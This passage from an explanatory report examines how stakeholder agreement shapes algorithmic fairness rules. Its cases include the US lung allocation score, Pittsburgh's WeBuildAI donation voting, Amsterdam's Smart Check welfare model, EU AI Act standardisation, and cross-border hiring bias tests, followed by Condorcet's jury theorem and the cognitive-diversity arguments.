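Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding. The 81% for distance can mislead because it compares a candidate at the donor's hospital with one more than 4,400 nautical miles away. The figure is much lower for more realistic distances, though distance still mattered more than anything else.

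The exercise probably influenced the weight for distance more than any other. The committee simulated weights for it from 6% to 40% before returning to the community's 10%. It halved the weight for past donors because few of them ever need a lung and the points would have had to come from other candidates. Miller and Alcorn say the community wanted urgency and later survival to each make up about a quarter of the score, but Alcorn's group-weighted figures are 18% and 19%. The community did treat the two as nearly equal, whereas committee members had given urgency 27% and later survival 10% in the same exercise.

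In the simulations, 435 candidates died while waiting under the old rules, and 260 died under the committee's equal weights for urgency and later survival. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival would have reduced the deaths to 231. The committee accepted more deaths on the waiting list because equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplants. Researchers at MIT had used machine learning to explore these trade-offs, but the score itself does not learn from data.

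A short calculation shows how the score works and what the recent revision changed. It uses the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). If a candidate can expect to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant, the points for urgency under the 2023 score are

25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24.

Because of the exponent, a lost day counts for more when few days remain. Points for survival after a transplant increase linearly and equal 25 × *s*/1826, where *s* is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the first five years.

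Suppose a lung becomes available and two adults with blood type O are on the list. Candidate A is listed at a hospital 600 nautical miles away and can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and 1,300 days after one. Candidate B is 40 miles away and can expect to live 200 days without a transplant and 1,450 days after one. Neither gets points for height, antibodies or past donation.

| | A, 2023 score | B, 2023 score | A, 2026 score | B, 2026 score |
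|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 3.42 | 9.20 | 3.23 |
| Later survival | 17.80 | 19.85 | 16.81 | 18.75 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 8.10 | 9.99 | 9.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 40.64 | 38.26 | 40.48 | 41.46 |

The lung goes first to A, who is sicker, under the 2023 score, but to B under the revision. OPTN raised the weight for distance from 10% to 15% and also made the points fall more steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles, so B's advantage from living closer grows from 1.89 points to 5.01.

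The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in the early results of the 2023 score. According to the trade magazine RT, the most urgent 5% of candidates were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system before 2017. But transplants for people with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, fell soon after the launch, which the committee had not expected. OPTN raised these patients' points in September 2023.

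The dispute over the revision began in October 2025, when the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that more lungs were going to patients out of ranking order. The increase coincided with the new score. OPTN's board changed the weights by emergency action on 20 November, reasoning that shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranking easier to follow. The change took effect in May 2026.

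The board was addressing a serious problem, because agreed weights don't protect patients if organs go to people outside the ranking. But it acted without consulting the public, and the Lung Transplant Foundation says the medical experts on the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In the public comments OPTN published, an anonymous transplant doctor argued that out-of-sequence transplants were already falling and that enforcing the existing rules would have been enough. The New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium complained to OPTN that nobody had released modelling comparable to the work behind the original weights.

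In the committee's 2021 simulations, raising the weight for distance from 10% to 15% increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles. These figures are only a rough guide because the simulations used the older scale for distance, and the new one could do better or worse. A later study by the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the revision and found that it affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, with type O patients among those who lose most.

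The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent, amends it or replaces it. The board could overrule, in one vote, weights that patients and doctors had taken more than two years to settle. Because it had to state the change in numbers, anyone can calculate which patients the change moves down the list.

### Food donations: a vote among models of people

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as shops to food pantries and other recipients. A staff member had to decide where to send each donation, and both efficiency and equity were at stake. Choosing the nearest pantry shortens the volunteer's drive, but another may serve poorer people or have gone longer without a delivery.

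*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes their solution, which they developed with donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of the recipient organisations. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by members of the same team, describes a few dozen voters and hundreds of possible recipient organisations. Asking dozens of people to vote on every food donation was impractical, so the researchers built a model of each person's judgement and used the models' votes instead.

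Participants first compared pairs of invented recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, poverty in the area and the date of the last donation. Machine learning turned these choices into a scoring rule for each participant. Participants could also write their own rule, compare the two and choose the one that represented them better. When a donation arrived, each participant's chosen rule ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A member of staff saw the organisations at the top of the combined list and made the final choice, which could overrule the ranking.

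One reason the researchers chose Borda is that its result is likely to stay the same even when learned models get some of their owners' preferences wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues proved this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). Rules that always follow the majority in head-to-head contests lack this property, because a few wrong predictions can reverse a close contest.

Participants proposed how much each group's vote should count, and the averages gave the staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. These weights can change which pantry gets the food. Suppose there are three pantries, North, East and South, and each first place earns two points and each second place one. The staff's models rank them North, South, East. The recipients' and volunteers' models rank them East, North, South, and the donors' models rank them East, South, North. With the participants'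 weights, North wins with 1.35 points to East's 1.08. If each group had a quarter of the vote, East would win with 1.5 points to North's 1. The participants had agreed to give the staff this influence, presumably because the staff knew the whole operation.

Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. The combined system distributed donations better than the charity's staff had, and participants considered the process fairer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions, a side effect that may have been just as useful.

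The system's designers reported these results, and their comparison used past donations rather than what happened to recipients after a launch. The setting was also favourable, because everyone involved wanted the food to reach hungry people and a pantry that missed one delivery could get the next. A kidney patient may not have a second chance, and people applying for welfare cannot assume that the institution consulting them is on their side.

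### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted software to pick out the benefit applications most in need of investigation. Officials hoped to prevent fraud and error while protecting applicants' rights, with fairness between groups as the main value. They knew that earlier systems had discriminated, and they followed most of the advice then available on avoiding discrimination.

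Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a form of machine learning that shows how much each input contributes to a result. The City of Amsterdam described it in a public register of algorithms. The model learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of information, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city had tested it for bias on characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth, and promised to decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The city also took advice from outside experts and consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits.

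The council opposed the project. It objected to using such a system on applicants at all, as well as to the details of the model, so improving the bias figures could not fully resolve its objections. The council could advise the city but had no veto, and the city went ahead.

The first version failed its bias test. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says it unfairly singled out migrants and men. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In a common version of the technique, the weights remove any link between group and outcome. Suppose investigators had found problems in 150 of 300 old files from migrants (50%) and 210 of 700 from other people (30%), or 36% overall. Counting each problem file from a migrant as 0.72 of a file and each clean one as 1.28 lowers the migrants'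 rate to 36%. Weights of 1.2 and 0.91 raise the other group to the same rate. The weighted files give a model less basis for treating migrants as suspicious.

After the correction, the test results looked good enough for the city to try Smart Check on real applications. In the pilot, the model was biased in a different direction and wrongly singled out Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting confirms that bias against women remained. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The city ended the project.

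Reweighting can only correct for patterns in old files. Those files may be about people caseworkers already found suspicious, who can differ from the full group of people applying in a given month. That may explain why a model that passed tests on past data failed on new applicants, though other causes, such as the conflict between fairness metrics, may also have contributed.

Amsterdam ran the pilot as a test that the system could fail, and this safeguard worked even though the model was not fair. The city measured bias on live applications and stopped when the results were bad. Elected officials made the final decision both times, first to proceed against the council's advice and then to stop. The pilot does not prove that the council was right in principle. If Smart Check had treated all groups alike, the council's members could still have objected to it, and the city would have had no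 figures to answer them with.

### What these cases can and cannot show

Case reports are good for learning how a process works and where it fails. It would be hard to learn from a survey that an anti-discrimination law could rule out the option a committee preferred, or that a corrected model could become biased against a different group. Case reports are much weaker evidence that consulting people improved the outcome. Highly sensitised kidney patients gained from the sliding scale, but a committee of doctors meeting in private might have adopted the same scale. None of the four cases includes a comparison with the same system built without stakeholders.

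The choice of cases also favours organisations that leave records. OPTN publishes its proposals and the comments on them, Amsterdam released its models and data after a public records request, and Lee's team were researchers who needed to publish. A private lender that asked its customers about fairness and then ignored them would probably leave nothing for an outsider to study. The journalists who investigated Smart Check chose it partly because earlier reporting had covered badly designed systems, and they wanted to know what happened when a city tried hard to do the job well. All four cases come from rich democracies, and three of them involve distributing something that nearly everyone on the list wants.

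People who stay away are harder to find in such records. *Power to the People?* (2022), which lists the Pittsburgh project as an example of participation, notes that abstaining can also be a way of taking part. The lung exercise reached 196 people through OPTN's website, meetings and professional networks. People with failing lungs who had not yet been referred by a hospital were unlikely to hear about it.

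A report's conclusion can also depend on when it was written. An account of the kidney reform written in 2015 could have described the race adjustment as accepted medical practice. An account of the lung score written in early 2025 would have ended with the community's 10% for distance still in force.

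## Agreement across sectors and countries through standards and law

The Pittsburgh charity's vote applied only to its own deliveries, and the lung score applies only to American patients. A company that sells hiring software to 500 employers cannot run a workshop at each one. Standards and laws can extend one group's agreement to many systems and places, including places where nobody took part in reaching it.

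The EU has made the most ambitious attempt. Its AI Act of 2024 puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring and many medical devices. The Act states these duties broadly. For example, providers (companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much, and technical standards are supposed to supply such details.

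### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Legislators write the "essential requirements", and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. For AI, it sent a first request to two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

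From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof. If an authority suspects that a hiring program keeps inadequate records, and the provider followed the standard, the authority has to show that the program breaks the law. A provider that didn't follow the standard would have to show that its own method was good enough. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, so providers can see which requirements the presumption covers.

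The first result was EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the publication of the standard's reference on 19 October 2026. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could have an exemplary quality system and still sell a lender a program that wrongly flags one group four times as often as another. Data quality, accuracy and human oversight are left to other standards.

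Those other standards have more time than legislators first allowed. Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and lending. That is 16 months later than planned, but the duties stay the same.

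An international standard doesn't always meet the purpose of a European law. ISO and IEC already had a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and Europe normally prefers to adopt international standards. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management because the two texts use "risk" differently. In management standards, the word usually refers to risks to an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it refers to risks to people's health, safety and rights.

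### Who agrees in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, write drafts in working groups, and seek consensus as ISO/IEC defines it. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. Trade unions and consumer groups can argue their positions in the working groups, but they can't take part in this vote.

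Accounts differ on which groups the experts come from. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, as Euronews (2025) reported. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The Commission cites a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

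Both counts could be accurate. They use different categories, so a self-employed consultant might appear under "consultancies" in the first and "independents" in the second. The people who answered a questionnaire on diversity may also differ from those who didn't. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

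Whether a committee has reached consensus depends, by definition, on whether an important part of the "concerned interests" still objects. If people outside the committee don't know whom the experts work for, they can't tell whether four objectors came from four consumer groups or were consultants with the same client. Likewise, when a committee reports no opposition, they can't tell which interests agreed.

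Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, a small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for much of this. Its operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, and cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and a large software company can assign an engineer to a committee for four years more easily than a charity can.

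### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent that January, had called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies and pointed to their code of conduct. But when participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the same code tells them not to reveal who said it or whom that person works for.

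The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, since a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission rejected applying the rules for expert groups as well. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its engineers.

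In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of their work. The decision nevertheless gave the complainant some support by encouraging the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggesting how to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicly announced the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

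### Six late drafts and a small group

By the autumn of 2025 the standards were badly behind schedule. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says this group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The working groups would receive each draft "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry then went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

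Experts who had negotiated these drafts for years could reasonably object that commenting on a text is different from having to agree to it. Choosing from people who are already active also favours organisations that can afford to take part. The most awkward part of the plan is that, if the formal vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a test of hiring software never includes applicants who use screen readers. Even if the objection were right, the first version could still appear unchanged. If the Commission accepted that version, providers could rely on it until the committee finished the second.

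CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the objection about late corrections. The Commission offers some protection, since it reviews standards and can refuse to cite a defective one. Waiting also had a drawback, because without standards each provider would have to decide alone what the Act required, which involves even less agreement than a small drafting group does.

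### Whether technical committees may decide questions of rights

Many people accept that committees should standardise plugs but don't think committees should interpret a right to equal treatment. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that EU policymakers seemed to rely on standards for guidance on fundamental rights, although standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC say in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the AI Act has blurred the line between what legislation must settle and what legislators may delegate. They want no lawmaking to be delegated, and they want societal groups to be able to influence the content of standards as well as attend the meetings.

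The Commission argues in its defence that it controls the start and end of the process. It writes the request, sends officials to meetings as observers, and reviews the result. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard. The Commission also considers industry's central role reasonable, because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users.

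Its own checklist shows how hard it is to write a precise standard without interpreting the law. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible and objectively verifiable tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard for bias in hiring software could, for example, require the lowest group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Testers could apply that rule, but the committee would have decided how much inequality the law tolerates. If the standard instead required the provider to choose a suitable measure and give reasons, the committee would interpret much less, but two providers could choose measures that conflict. IEEE 7000 takes the second approach, prescribing steps but leaving the threshold to the company, which is unelected, as the committee is.

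The Act's general wording also weakens the formal objection. A government has to argue that the standard doesn't satisfy the Act, which is hard when a requirement is as general as "examine for biases". The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if a standard is deficient or missing, but the Commission had no plans to do so when it answered the Ombudsman. Common specifications would give the decision to a public institution answerable to the Parliament, though its officials know less about testing software and would still have to pick a number.

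Some of the technical work can be separated from the value judgments. Engineers are well placed to say how many test cases are needed for a meaningful false positive rate, or how to record the data so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. Legislators and courts should decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, but they have mostly avoided giving a number, so the committee keeps having to consider the question.

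### Agreement within a profession: FUTURE-AI

Agreement can also spread through a sector. In 2025, Lekadir and colleagues published FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in health care, in the *BMJ*. The 117 experts who worked on it came from 50 countries and included AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists. The project grew out of a network of European research projects on medical imaging, and reaching consensus took two years.

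The group used a modified form of the Delphi method. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again after reading it. The rounds continue until opinions settle. Because the experts answer privately, a prominent expert cannot dominate the others. In this modified version, the experts also commented on drafts and discussed them. A known weakness of the method is that the final figures don't show why people changed their answers. Someone who sees that 90% of colleagues disagree may switch because those colleagues have a good reason, or simply because there are so many of them.

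The result is 30 recommendations. Twenty-three come under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The other seven are general, such as involving stakeholders throughout and planning for privacy. The experts rated how strongly they recommended each one, separately for early research and for tools ready for use, so a university prototype doesn't need the same documentation as a product used on a hospital ward.

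A hospital that adopts the guideline must still make most of the specific decisions. Under the fairness recommendations, developers should identify possible sources of bias, collect the relevant patient attributes and evaluate the tool for bias, but the recommendations don't specify which of the metrics that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute to use. The recommendation on local validity calls for evidence that the tool works where clinicians will use it. A model trained on scans from Barcelona, for example, may do worse with an older machine in Nairobi. Developers should also work out with users whether the tool needs explanations and of what kind, but no recommendation covers whether the daughter may read them.

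FUTURE-AI's generality probably made agreement across 50 countries possible. A panel that tried to set one rule on family access would have faced the differences between Seoul, Shenzhen and Riyadh in its first round. FUTURE-AI is therefore most useful as a list of questions that a hospital must not skip. It is also not binding, so its influence depends on whether developers, journals and buyers ask for it.

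### One hiring test under two legal systems

Differences between countries are easier to see in a single requirement. Suppose a company that sells a program for screening job applications wants to know whether it must check for unequal outcomes. In one month, the program invites 30% of men (120 of 400) and 23% of women (69 of 300) to interview.

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted guidelines with a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was generally evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 23/30, or 0.77, so the program fails. Six more invitations to women would raise their rate to 25% and the ratio to 0.83, and the program would pass. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 did not guarantee compliance, because a smaller gap can still be significant. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of 30% against 25% about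 one time in seven. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would produce it less than once in 100,000 times, although the ratio would still be 0.83.

EU law has no such number. Its equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of, for example, one sex, ethnic origin or age at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. In 1999 the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had qualified. The Court thought this gap did not look considerable at first sight, but added that a smaller gap that persisted for many years might also be evidence of discrimination, which leaves testers without a fixed pass mark.

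| | European Union | United States, federal level |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a claim | Indirect discrimination | Disparate impact |
| Numerical guide | None | Four-fifths rule, plus statistical significance |
| Employer's defence | A legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means | The practice is job-related and a business necessity |
| Duty on the software's provider to look for bias before sale | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No general duty |

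The two systems were once closer in practice than the table suggests. American courts have recognised disparate impact since 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act in the workplace, explained how employers could apply the four-fifths rule to AI. It withdrew that guidance in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

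An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still go to court themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged people over 40. American employers now have less reason to expect a federal investigation, but unequal outcomes may still expose them to lawsuits. European policy has moved the other way by adding a duty on providers, though later than planned.

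Between January and September 2025, a hiring requirement that American agencies had treated as settled for decades lost most of its official support because the government changed, not because engineers on either side had learned anything new about hiring. Anyone extending an agreement from one country to another has to consider how long it will last in each.

### Options for a system used in both places

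A provider that sells the program in Dublin and in Dallas could follow the strictest rule everywhere. For every customer, it would examine its data for bias as the AI Act requires, calculate the four-fifths ratio and test for statistical significance. One product is simpler to maintain than two, and American applicants would get checks that federal agencies no longer demand. This would require extra testing, however, and some of the necessary data may be missing. Many American employers ask applicants about race to report on it, while French employers generally don't record ethnic origin. The AI Act lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

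A bigger difficulty with following the strictest rule is that the rules can't all be ranked by strictness. Suppose the provider closes the gap between men and women by setting the cut-off for an invitation at 70 for men and 66 for women. American law has forbidden separate cut-offs by race or sex since 1991, so an American court would question this fix, but a European regulator might question the provider for doing nothing about the gap. The provider would do better to look for the cause. If the program marks people down for a two-year break in employment, and such a break does little to predict how well they work, removing that criterion narrows the gap and is easier to defend in both places.

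Another possibility is a shared minimum, consisting of the requirements that both systems share. Both prohibit deliberate discrimination, so the provider could confirm that the program doesn't use sex or ethnic origin to mark anyone down. This would cost little, and few people would oppose it. But it would miss the employment break, and from December 2027 it would fall short of the provider's duties in the EU. The minimum also shrinks whenever one of the governments withdraws one of the shared requirements.

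The provider could instead build local versions, as the hospital protocol for Korea and China does with its three modes. Each version can then follow local law and expectations. But every update needs two rounds of tests, each with fewer applicants, which makes real gaps harder to tell from chance. Someone also has to decide which version applies when a person in Dublin applies for a job in Dallas. And a local version can entrench whatever the local majority or government prefers, including a preference not to check for gaps.

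For this product, a common core with local additions seems the least bad arrangement. The provider would run the same tests for unequal outcomes in every country and keep the results, since the tests cost little to run once the software exists. It would then set thresholds, permitted corrections and explanations to applicants country by country. This works only where countries' values differ by degree. If one legal system required the family's consent to treatment and another forbade asking for it, no common requirement could satisfy both.

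### Bringing the decision back to the deployment

Standards describe a product before anyone knows where it will be used. Article 27 of the AI Act adds an assessment by the organisation that uses the product. Before putting certain high-risk systems into service, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It reports the result to the national authority.

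The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, life and health insurers, and lenders that score people's creditworthiness, so the lender in the fairness examples would have to write an assessment. An ordinary private employer that buys the hiring program would not. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant usually would not either, even if it is public, because Article 27 applies to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices.

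Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have needed an assessment too. The city would have had to name migrants and women among the people at risk and say what it would do if the model treated them unfairly, which it had largely done anyway. The Participation Council would not have gained a veto. A recital, which explains the Act's aims but isn't binding, suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate. An organisation can meet the article itself with a form filled in by its lawyers, so the assessment makes someone think about the deployment context but doesn't require the agreement of anyone in it.

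### Citizens' assemblies across borders

Almost everyone who takes part in these processes is an expert or represents an organisation. Some political theorists and campaigners have instead proposed transnational citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lottery from many countries hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2020 John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global assembly on genome editing, and others have since suggested one on AI. The Global Assembly of 2021 is a partial precedent, in which 100 people from around the world met online to discuss the climate crisis before the UN summit in Glasgow.

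Members of an assembly would hear from one another why a rule that seems obvious in one country is offensive in another. Officials could not replace this by adding up national consultations, since Ostrogorski's paradox shows that separate local majorities may not amount to general support. But with 100 seats for eight billion people, or one for every 80 million, India would get about 18 and most countries none. Interpreters and facilitators would strongly influence what members understood each other to mean by "dignity". No government has to follow the recommendations. An assembly might be more useful for deciding which differences between countries a shared standard should leave alone than for choosing a number such as 0.8.

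## When agreement is evidence of being right

Agreement can make a requirement easier to accept. Many people also assume that a rule a group has agreed on is more likely to be right than one a designer chose alone. The strongest case for this comes from probability theory. Judges who each make mistakes can be very reliable together because their mistakes tend to cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

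In 1785, Condorcet described voting cycles and also proved the basic result on when agreement is evidence of being right. Suppose a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what the group decides. The theorem has two conditions, competence and independence. Competence means that every member has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that it is above one half. Independence means that whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%.

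With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives the results for larger groups.

| Group size | Independent members, each right 60% of the time | Independent members, each right 40% of the time | Members with shared evidence, each right 60% of the time |
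|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 75% |

If members do slightly worse than a coin toss, enlarging the group makes it more likely to be wrong. The last column assumes that members are not independent and all rely on the same evidence, which is sound in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% when it is misleading, or 60% of the time overall. A large group gets nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is never right more than 75% of the time overall.

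Unanimity also means much less when members rely on shared evidence. If eleven independent members all agree, the odds that they are right are 0.6¹¹ to 0.4¹¹, or about 86 to 1. In the last column's example, the odds are only about 3 to 1, the same as the odds that the evidence was sound.

A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it does not restore independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes are still correlated if they have common causes, such as the same witness reports, concepts or methods. Shared training has this effect, which may help to explain why kidney specialists agreed on the race adjustment for so long. Shared interests can also have this effect. If the supplier of a hospital assistant pays everybody on a panel, the members' errors will probably favour the supplier.

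Looking only at cases with the same common causes may restore independence, but some of those cases involve misleading evidence. Members usually do worse than chance in them, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich (2008) concludes that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both conditions. A later version of the theorem assumes only that members are more often in favourable circumstances than in equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better under this version, but their accuracy has a ceiling, like the 75% in the table.

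Members also differ in ability. A specialist who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the vote is right only 79% of the time. For a factual question such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a hospital might therefore do better to ask its best radiologist than to hold a vote.

### The argument from cognitive diversity

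If common causes are the problem, including people who think differently should help. *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) argues that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on cognitive diversity than on individual ability. Cognitive diversity means that people use different models of the world to interpret problems and make predictions. Nobody can know in advance which problems a society will face, so nobody can choose the right experts for all of them. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of models. The participants discuss the problem and then decide by majority vote. In later work, Landemore recommends replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

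The claim that diversity matters more than ability relies on a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with four possible solutions. These could be four versions of a consent screen.

| Version | Score | Designer A turns it into | Designer B turns it into |
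|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Version 2 | No change |
| 2 | 50 | No change | Version 3 |
| 3 | 75 | Version 4 | No change |
| 4 | 100 | No change | No change |

If each version is equally likely as a starting point, A alone averages a score of 75 and B alone about 69. Several copies of A would do no better than one, because they would all get stuck at version 2. A and B together always reach version 4.

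Romaniega's main objection is that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that even the best individual sometimes gets stuck, that each imperfect solution can be improved by someone, and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. The large random group then has everyone it needs to reach the best solution, probably including the best individual, while the "best" team consists of copies of one person. The theorem does not compare a firm's 20 top-scoring applicants with 20 random ones, the example Hong and Page used to introduce it. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which members can block one another and the abler group wins. This theorem is not meant to describe society either, only to show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

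For decisions about values, the theorem's most damaging assumption is that everybody scores the solutions in the same way. If a patient thinks version 4 is best and a relative prefers version 3, the relative will undo the change that the patient welcomed. The theorem also cannot apply when there are only two options, such as whether to deploy an assistant. It assumes that nobody always finds the best option, but with only two, anyone able to improve on the worse option would always find the better one.

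Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises a related "oracle assumption", roughly that people will recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it. Benson thinks this underestimates how complex political problems are, but still defends the value of diversity with a different model. Defending diversity seems reasonable, since the health workers in the Dutch lung trial caught one omission by the researchers, and a more varied group would probably have caught others. Diversity helps find considerations that others have missed, but the Hong-Page theorem gives no reason to think that a diverse group will weigh them correctly.

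### Experiments where the answer is known

Researchers can test how agreement relates to accuracy by asking factual questions. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate estimates of figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times without talking to one another. Between attempts, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing about the others' answers.

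When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true answer tended to end up nearer its edge or outside it. Someone who consulted such a group would have seen close agreement around a wrong number.

Lorenz and colleagues measured these effects with an identity in which all the errors are squared:

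collective error = average individual error − diversity

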